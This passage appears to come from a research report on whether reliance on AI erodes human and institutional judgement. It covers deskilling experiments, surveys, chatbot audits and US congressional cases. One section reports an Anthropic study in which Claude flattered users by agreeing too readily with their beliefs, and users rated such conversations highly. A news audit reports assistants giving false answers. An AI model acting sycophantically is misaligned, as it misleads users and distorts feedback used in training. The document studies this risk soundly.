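The experiments show that people did not notice when they had reached a subject on which the AI was unreliable. They don't show that people trust AI too much in general. When the researchers tried some leading models on the same questions, the models all failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to believe this one. An official could easily make the same mistake if she used a system that was reliable on routine questions to assess an unfamiliar kind of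 safety test. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

Officials may be more careful than people paid 30 pence to answer film questions online. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated advice. But officials may also be judged on whether they deliver an answer at all. If a minister expects one by Friday, "we can't tell from this evidence" may be the right response but look like a failure to do the job.

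### Trying less while help is available

Accepting an answer takes less work than finding one, so we might expect people to make less effort when they have AI help. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when software marked suspicious growths on the screen. In a similar experiment with mammograms, doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

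A doctor who spends less time searching the screen may have more attention for the patient, so making less effort isn't harmful in itself. It becomes harmful when the software misses something, or when people get too little practice to keep a skill. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, even a sensible reduction in effort leaves later generations with less shared knowledge.

Three studies from 2025 are weaker evidence than their frequent citation suggests. Michael Gerlich compared people's use of AI tools with their critical thinking at one point in time, so people who already thought less critically may have turned to AI more.

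Lee and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own thinking. These reports are useful for learning how people experience AI, but someone may feel that she thought less simply because the task went smoothly, and people may not notice that they have stopped checking. Participants in the film experiments were most confident when they were most often wrong, which is a good reason to test performance as well as ask about it.

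Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity while people wrote essays with and without AI, but their sample was small. For example, in a study with 20 people per group, a difference between the groups would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the study would usually miss it, and would exaggerate it about threefold or more when it did detect it. Lower brain activity during a task also doesn't show that a skill has been lost, because people might be expected to think less about any part of a task they hand to a tool.

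### Doing worse once the help has gone

To find out whether people lose anything by using AI, researchers have to take it away and test them. Grace Liu and colleagues did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone received 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and compared the two groups on the last three problems.

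| Experiment | People analysed | Solved at the end, never had AI | Solved at the end, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

In the first version, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass this check by copying answers, so more of those who couldn't do fractions stayed in the AI group. In the improved version, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before any AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost its AI. The gap in problems solved fell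 from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions, and the gap in problems skipped was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the improved version, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so some of these differences probably reflect differences between the people who made each choice. Those who had AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had any help.

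It is also unclear how much of this is deskilling. While the AI users were copying answers, the control group was practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The final problems were also harder than those in the initial test, so the experiment doesn't compare people's earlier and later performance on equally hard questions. The AI users may have missed a chance to improve, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling", rather than lost a skill they already had. That would still matter for people learning a job.

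The skipped problems suggest that willingness plays a part too, since people weren't penalized for skipping or for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. This would make people more likely to ask for help next time. They also suggest that people who seldom work alone never find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them.

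The researchers tested people within minutes of removing the AI, after a session of about 15 minutes, so the effect could wear off by the next day or build up over years. They cite two randomised studies of ordinary learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that secondary school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and André Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. These findings make it less likely that the effect comes only from the surprise of losing a sidebar, though none of these studies involved people who had already mastered the skill.

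### Experienced doctors

The most widely discussed evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average.

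The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 6 points (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it. If AI caused the fall, a few months of part-time use was enough to make the doctors noticeably worse at something they had done for decades.

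However, a before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI was the cause, because other things may have changed over the same period. In a randomised trial, such changes affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. If detection had fallen by six points at clinics with AI and by five at similar clinics without it, AI would account for only one point.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

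Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors also knew whether the software was on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies this study as the only one with direct evidence of deskilling, but lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations.

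The results of the examinations that did use AI are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. In a randomised trial, the same software had increased detection by about 20%. The Polish figures fit two explanations. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection with or without AI. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that the doctors' own detection had fallen and the software only partly made up for it. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

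*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the rates before AI and after its removal were about the same. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The researchers found no statistically significant sign of deskilling in either group.

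This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones would probably have improved during that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss.

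If both studies are right, the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without forgetting how to find adenomas. For officials who use AI every day, this would be easier to manage than lost skill, because regular periods of working without AI might be enough to correct the problem. To test this explanation, researchers could randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then measure their unaided work during that period and several months after it.

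### When AI improves learning

AI can also leave people better at a task. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) studied 270 secondary school pupils who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. Their task was closer to governing than fractions are, because they had to weigh evidence, costs and competing interests, and there was no single correct answer.

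One group of pupils investigated the problem with an AI assistant, another investigated it with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. The researchers scored the pupils' written reasoning before and after, on a scale from 7 to 28. The AI group gained 6.0 points, the group that investigated without AI gained 4.6, and the group with ordinary lessons gained 2.6. The pupils had the AI only during supervised lessons, so the gains should reflect what they could do without it.

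The assistant worked very differently from the one in the fraction experiments. Its instructions were to ask questions, press pupils for evidence, point out people whose interests they had overlooked, and refuse to make the decision. The pupils had learned beforehand that a fluent answer can be wrong, and how to check the AI's claims against the sources provided. Each pupil checked about eight times on average, and those who checked more often improved more. This doesn't prove that checking caused the improvement, because keen pupils may have both checked more and improved more.

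The AI's contribution is less certain than the figures suggest. The researchers assigned whole classes to each method, and if a class had about 25 pupils, each group contained only three or four classes, so one unusually good teacher could explain much of the difference. The briefing on how to check claims may also have helped the AI group, largely independently of the AI. Investigating without AI added 2.0 points to the gain from ordinary lessons, and using AI added another 1.4, so the teaching method probably mattered at least as much as the AI.

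Bastani and colleagues' randomised study supports the same conclusion. They also tested a version of GPT-4 designed to guide pupils through problems, which reduced the harm to their later performance but didn't remove it. The Norwegian doctors used software that marked polyps for them. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while it was on but didn't clearly improve afterwards. Across these studies, people seem to retain more skill when the AI leaves the reasoning to them. Software that points out the answer can still be useful, but we shouldn't expect people to learn from using it.

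People may not choose such designs. Most of the AI users in the improved fraction experiment asked directly for the answers, although they could have asked for hints. Pupils in a supervised lesson could only use an assistant that kept asking questions, but an official with a deadline could open a different chatbot.

### From people to institutions

These experiments don't show that a ministry or regulator would get worse at its job. Institutions can survive mistakes by individuals if colleagues catch them. They can also lose the ability to judge even if none of their staff forgets anything, because staff retire and their replacements may never have learned to judge well.

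In an essay published in Social Europe in June 2026, Šucha argues that replacing staff with AI erodes an institution's judgement. Much of that judgement exists only in its people, who learn over years of practice which precedent fits an odd case or which line in a budget hides a problem. When AI lets a ministry produce the same work with fewer staff, the ministry cuts junior posts first, because AI can most easily match their output. But those are also the posts in which people learn to judge. The ministry continues to produce good briefings for years, but eventually it has too few people who can tell when a confidently written briefing is wrong.

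Šucha thinks institutions may decline faster than individuals. A person may notice that she relies too much on a tool and stop. A ministry that cuts junior posts saves money immediately, but whoever is in charge years later has to deal with the harm, and no manager is responsible for making sure the ministry could still function without AI. Its usual measures, such as how many cases it handles and how quickly, won't reveal the problem because AI maintains its performance on them.

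To see how long the delay could be, suppose a ministry hires 10 junior officials a year, who need 10 years to become experienced and then stay for another 20. It has 200 experienced officials. If it halves its hiring, it will still have 200 ten years later. The number then falls by five a year until it reaches 100, thirty years after the cut. These numbers are invented, but any institution that trains its own experts would have some delay. Chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, so it is too early to have tested the argument by waiting for ministries to fail.

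Each step could be wrong. The essay cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. That is roughly 5% of an eight-hour day, equivalent to 54 posts in a ministry of 1,000, but the ministry might use the time for other work instead of cutting posts. If it did cut junior posts, the remaining juniors might move to harder cases sooner and learn faster. It could also recruit experienced people from elsewhere, unless every employer had made the same cuts. It is also an assumption that junior officials learn judgement from the tasks AI takes over. They may learn a good deal from drafting a brief for a minister, but probably very little from formatting its tables.

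The argument predicts that output will stay good, so good output isn't evidence against it. Šucha proposes a separate test, a "dependency index" that would regularly compare what staff can do with and without AI. But the gap between the two scores could grow without anyone's judgment getting worse. If officials scored 80 with AI and 70 without it, and a better model then raised the assisted score to 90, the gap would double even though the unassisted score hadn't changed. To detect a decline in unassisted judgment, an institution would have to track the unassisted score separately, using cases of the same difficulty each year.

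It would also need to separate ability from effort, which the colonoscopy studies did not do. An announced test shows what officials can do when they are trying. Slipping a few flawed briefings into their ordinary work, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, would show what they catch on a normal day. Officials who did well on the test but missed the planted errors would be paying too little attention, while those who did badly on both would probably lack the skill.

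The strongest evidence for Šucha's argument would come from comparing departments that adopted AI at different times, ideally in random order. If Šucha is right, early adopters should cut more junior posts than the others while producing just as much. Officials who joined after their department adopted AI should then catch fewer planted errors than earlier recruits did after the same number of years in the job. If they caught just as many, or if the departments kept their junior posts, that would seriously weaken the argument. A difference in hiring could appear within a year or two, well before any shortage of experienced staff.

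## Surveys, usage records and audits

The experiments with AI help lasted from minutes to months. Surveys cover whole countries, and asking the same questions every year could show a decline over a longer period. But the questions would need to have right answers, and most surveys about AI ask people what they have heard, how they feel or which tools they use.

### What the repeated questions measure

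The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and another 3,488 adults in June. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the main February results, and a companion report, *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), covers awareness of AI. The broadest source on news habits is the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an annual survey in 48 countries and territories.

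| Question | What it measures | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard or read "a lot" about AI (US) | Awareness | 26% (2022) | 48% |
| Uses AI chatbots (US) | Use | 33% (2024) | 49% |
| Has little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Confidence | 62% (2024) | 67% |
| Has little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Confidence | 59% (2024) | 59% |
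| Is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | Attitude | 37% (2021) | 52% |
| Uses AI chatbots for news each week (worldwide) | Use | 7% (2025) | 10% |

None of these questions tests knowledge. The questions about awareness come closest, and awareness has risen, contrary to a simple story of decline. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may know chatbots well but have little idea how to assess a company that runs thousands of agents.

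Pew also changed some of its wording in 2026, so part of the rise in chatbot use may come from the new wording. Most of the rise is probably real, because the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 under the old wording.

Even an apparent gap in knowledge can be hard to interpret. In June, 33% of Americans told Pew Research Center they weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. That might be ignorance, but it might also be a sensible answer, since which country is ahead depends on whether one compares the best models, the supply of chips or how widely people use the technology. A better test would use questions with agreed answers, such as whether the law requires developers to let the government examine a model before release, and update those answers when the law changed.

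The figures on confidence in government partly reflect party loyalty. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans who doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats who doubted it rose from 54% to 74%. The government's ability to regulate AI can't have both improved and worsened, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than its technical competence.

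People can distrust the government without wanting AI to govern them instead. In the February survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to help. These answers suggest that many people would like AI to slow down but doubt that the government will manage it well. Researchers would have to ask people to choose between AI and their elected representatives for a particular decision to find out whether they trust AI more. A voter might trust a chatbot to explain a tax bill but still want the decision made by someone she can vote out.

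### News from chatbots

Only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute survey said AI was their main source of news. Weekly use grew mostly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. It did not rise in Britain or the US, according to Press Gazette. Pew found that 13% of Americans get news from chatbots, but that includes people who do so less than once a week.

Many more people read AI-written information without seeking it out. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Surveys that cover only chatbots therefore leave out much of AI's possible influence on what people know about politics, although Google restricts its summaries for breaking news.

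People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. Weekly use is 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. Users might therefore do better than non-users on a current affairs quiz because of their interest in news, even if AI had reduced what they know.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, which may help them understand a story. But 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, and so hand over part of the judging. The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 countries and territories whether they click through to the original reporting. About 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through. People may exaggerate how often they check.

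Chatbot users are also much more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%). People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, or using them may build trust, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

The University of Oxford, where the Reuters Institute is based, reports that 37% of people now trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 places surveyed this year. The decline could make AI harder to govern if voters stop believing accurate reports about AI, but it might also be a reasonable response to worse reporting. Chatbots probably didn't cause most of the decline, since so few people rely on them for news.

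### Expert forecasts

Experts know more about AI than voters do, but they have often failed to predict how fast it would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

Such errors can be large. In a tournament the institute held in 2022, AI experts on average gave less than a 10% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying.

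The experts made that forecast before ChatGPT came out, so reliance on chatbots can't explain their mistake. The errors also don't show that experts have become worse at forecasting. Suppose a benchmark score has risen by 10 points a year, and experts expect it to rise by another 10. If progress then doubles in speed, the same method that worked perfectly the year before will give a forecast that is 10 points too low, which is a relative shortfall. Alternatively, experts may always have been too cautious about AI, in which case the baseline was low.

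To show an absolute decline, researchers would have to compare forecasts made in different years that looked equally far ahead, on questions that were equally hard to predict. It is difficult to find equally hard questions while the field is speeding up. Whatever the cause, though, governments face much the same practical problem. An agency that plans for a capability to arrive in 2030 loses three years of preparation if it arrives in 2027.

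Forecasting is only one of the skills needed to govern AI. An expert who wrongly predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be good at finding flaws in a safety test.

### When users hand over their judgement

Usage records can show behaviour that people forget or wouldn't admit to in a survey. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and one of their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

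The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy first when that isn't what she cares about most. Or she might understand the issue but be short of time, and send the authorities an AI-written comment that misstates her position.

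The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. The analysis worked as follows:

1. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger Claude model, Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent.
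4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

The most common severe rating was for potential to create false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If these conversations were spread evenly among users, someone who had ten conversations a week would have one every two and a half years. They probably aren't, since some users showed signs of crisis or dependence, but the researchers couldn't track individuals across conversations. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this rating daily.

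Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with about 5% on society and culture and under 1% on software development. Society and culture is probably the closest of the three to politics. In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude for moral verdicts on public figures and institutions and accepted them without question.

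In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what they already thought (sycophancy) than to invent facts, which it seldom did. Users then built on its agreement. There were signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that they had taken actions they didn't stand behind in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who don't realise they have been misled won't say so, and those who regret sending a message may never return to the chat.

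The ratings are approximate. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

It is less certain whether the problem is growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

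Part of the rise could come from changes in who gives ratings and why. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, or 5%. If a better model makes fewer basic mistakes and users submit 300 fewer complaints about them, the same 50 make up about 7% of the remaining 700. The rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a single cause.

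Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also rated conversations highly when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values, perhaps because they regretted it. A developer that trained directly on these ratings could reward a model for producing such harmful conversations.

The researchers tested this risk with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour and helps to steer training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answer the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way didn't much change how likely Claude was to take over. Anthropic's preference model therefore didn't reflect users' apparent liking for answers that take over, but it didn't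 correct for it either.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in finding that its product does little harm, and it used its own models to rate the conversations. But it also published several unflattering results and the instructions it gave the models, so other developers could repeat the study on their own chatbots. Outsiders can check the method but not the conversations. The rates for other companies' systems could be quite different, since their models and users differ.

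The study also isn't designed to detect a loss of ability. Someone who lets Claude write her comment on the forest may be able to write a better one herself. The same uncertainty applies to legislators. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. A member who does so may understand the bill thoroughly or may not have read it, and only a test of her knowledge would show which is true.

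### Checking the answers

Relying on a chatbot does less harm if its answers are good. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international tests of AI answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions, and journalists assessed 2,709 answers.

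The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as citing an article that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini did far worse than the others, and without it the overall figure would have been about 34%.

The assistants did well on simple facts and badly on stories that were changing quickly or open to interpretation. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether President Trump was starting a trade war. Questions about AI policy are often more like the trade war question, because the facts change quickly and the people involved disagree about what they mean.

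An assistant can also talk someone out of a correct belief. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station after planning to stay for eight days. When Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked Gemini why astronauts had been stuck in space, it told them this hadn't happened. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, so users had few warnings that an answer might be unreliable.

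The EBU has an interest in finding faults, because broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences and it wants tighter rules for those companies. Anthropic, likewise, has an interest in finding few. The questions also included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Most users wouldn't make that request, so it may have created some sourcing problems that they would never see.

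The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can be roughly compared over time. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

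The EBU said in its press release (EBU, 2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the 45% figure shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

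*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, that had similar results. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly support conspiracy theories. An audit that counted only factual errors would miss these failures.

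For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. But some answers gave outdated information as if it were current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone who asked about AI law could easily run into both problems, since the rules are new and differ from place to place.

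Audits like these measure the chatbots and not the people who read their answers, who may check less as chatbots improve. According to BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, already say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Suppose 37% of answers have a significant problem and readers notice half of these problems, so about 18% of answers mislead them. If a better chatbot cut the share of answers with problems to 20%, an audit of the answers alone would record a large improvement. But if readers had grown used to trusting the chatbot and noticed only one problem in ten, 18% of answers would still mislead them.

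## Case records of governments deciding about AI

To find out whether poor judgement leads to poor decisions, we have to look at decisions governments have made. An audit can show that a chatbot gave a wrong answer about AI law, but not that a legislator believed the answer and voted badly because of it. The important questions in each case are what the decision-makers knew, why they didn't know more, whether AI contributed, and whether anyone caught the mistake.

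Cases like these are a biased sample because they include only mistakes that someone noticed, such as an invented reference that someone checked. They therefore make governments look better at correcting themselves than they are. They may also make governments look more careless than they are, since journalists rarely write about bills that every legislator read. The cases are useful for learning how failures happen, but not for estimating how often they happen.

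### A legislature without its own experts

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. He and others wanted Congress to have its own advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created that office in 1972, and over the next two decades it produced about 750 reports and papers on the likely effects of new technologies. It set out options without recommending any, and a board with equal numbers of members from each party oversaw its work.

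Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $21 million a year. Members had information about its value. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, told the House that the office had done good work but that other bodies could do the same work. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service for about $15 million a year, but his plan failed.

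Critics also complained about delays, because reports could take 18 months or more and some came out after Congress had decided. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, particularly after it cast doubt on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that the shield clearly wouldn't have worked as claimed. Any office that assesses AI will also face accusations of bias, some of them correct, from people who dislike its findings.

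AI had nothing to do with the closure. It is hard to tell whether Congress made worse laws afterwards, since nobody can rerun those years with the office still open, but staff numbers are easier to compare. In the office's last decade, the law capped its own staff at 143, although the office also hired many contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gradually took over some of the work and completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then set up a science and technology team of 49 people. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected that the team would grow to 175 people that year, and reported that the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024.

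Congress lost much of its specialist staff, managed for more than twenty years with few replacements, and then rebuilt. Washington Monthly (2023) credited the new team with giving members the help they needed on computer chips. This is some evidence against the idea that a loss of capacity must perpetuate itself, because Congress rebuilt the staff without having them to advise it. But governments may not have twenty years to make AI policy.

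The recovery could also reverse. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that GAO avoided a proposed 40% budget cut but lost almost 200 employees. The worst-affected group was information technology, which is separate from the science team. A draft bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would give the science team a basis in law. That might help, but the Office of Technology Assessment had one too, and Congress closed the office by ending its funding, without ever repealing the law.

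Even a fully restored office would struggle to keep up with AI if its reports took 18 months. GAO's consultations and two-page explainers are faster, though they can't go as deep. Hiring more people would only partly close the gap between the pace of assessment and the pace of AI.

Congress never had a period of strong technical understanding that it could now lose. Prospect (2026) recalls a senator who in 2006 described the internet as "a series of tubes", and another who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money if it was free. The magazine says that few British MPs understood the financial products behind the 2008 crash, or the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. People remember these anecdotes because they're embarrassing, so they are weak evidence about the average legislator. Prospect's count of expert legislators is even weaker evidence, because it came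 from asking chatbots how many had the expertise to question AI developers. The chatbots named one MP and four members of Congress.

The executive branch has been losing experts more recently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes large staff cuts at US federal agencies over the same two years in which those agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The cuts followed presidential orders to shrink the government, so the timing doesn't show that AI replaced the experts. But the cuts leave fewer people to notice when an agency's AI system goes wrong.

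Caputo partly agrees with people who want a simpler government, because the expertise agencies need to deal with complicated technology also makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. He argues that the Supreme Court has tried to solve this by moving power to judges and the president, whose decisions are easier to attribute, and that this makes government less capable just when governing AI requires more capability. He would rather use AI to explain agencies' reasoning to their overseers, and keep a file on each AI system that records its purpose, tests and changes. This would depend on overseers being able to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one, and the film-question experiments give some reason to doubt that they can.

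### A clause that a supporter hadn't noticed

On Sunday 11 May 2025, Republicans on a House committee published their part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The committee approved this part of the bill early the following Wednesday, after an attempt to remove the ban failed (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to the IAPP.

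Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill. On 3 June she wrote that she hadn't known it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had. Two days later she told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, MeriTalk reported. The bill passed by one vote, so a no from her could have defeated it, though party leaders might have dropped the clause or found another vote.

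Marjorie Taylor Greene could have known about the AI clause before the vote. It had been public for eleven days, and six days before the vote Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press report that it had outraged state governments. But the clause was only about 450 words in a bill of more than 1,000 pages. In Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* (2025), Greene says that members don't get the full text until very close to the vote. Committee members had also changed the clause's wording before it reached the floor, so anyone who had read the first version would have needed to read it again.

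This was a failure of attention. Greene didn't need technical knowledge to oppose the ban, since she objected to it for taking power away from the states. AI didn't cause the mistake. Searching the text for "artificial intelligence" would have prevented it, and an AI summary might have too. Her account is also convenient, because a member who had known about the clause and changed her mind after the backlash would have had a good reason to say she had missed it.

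Many who voted for the ban on state AI rules knew what it was. Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. One of them, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in AI, which is rare in Congress, so his support doesn't suggest a lack of understanding. At the June hearing, expert witnesses generally agreed that conflicting state laws could limit innovation, but said they couldn't predict what rules AI would need in ten years. That seems a strong argument against a ten-year ban, though not necessarily against a shorter one.

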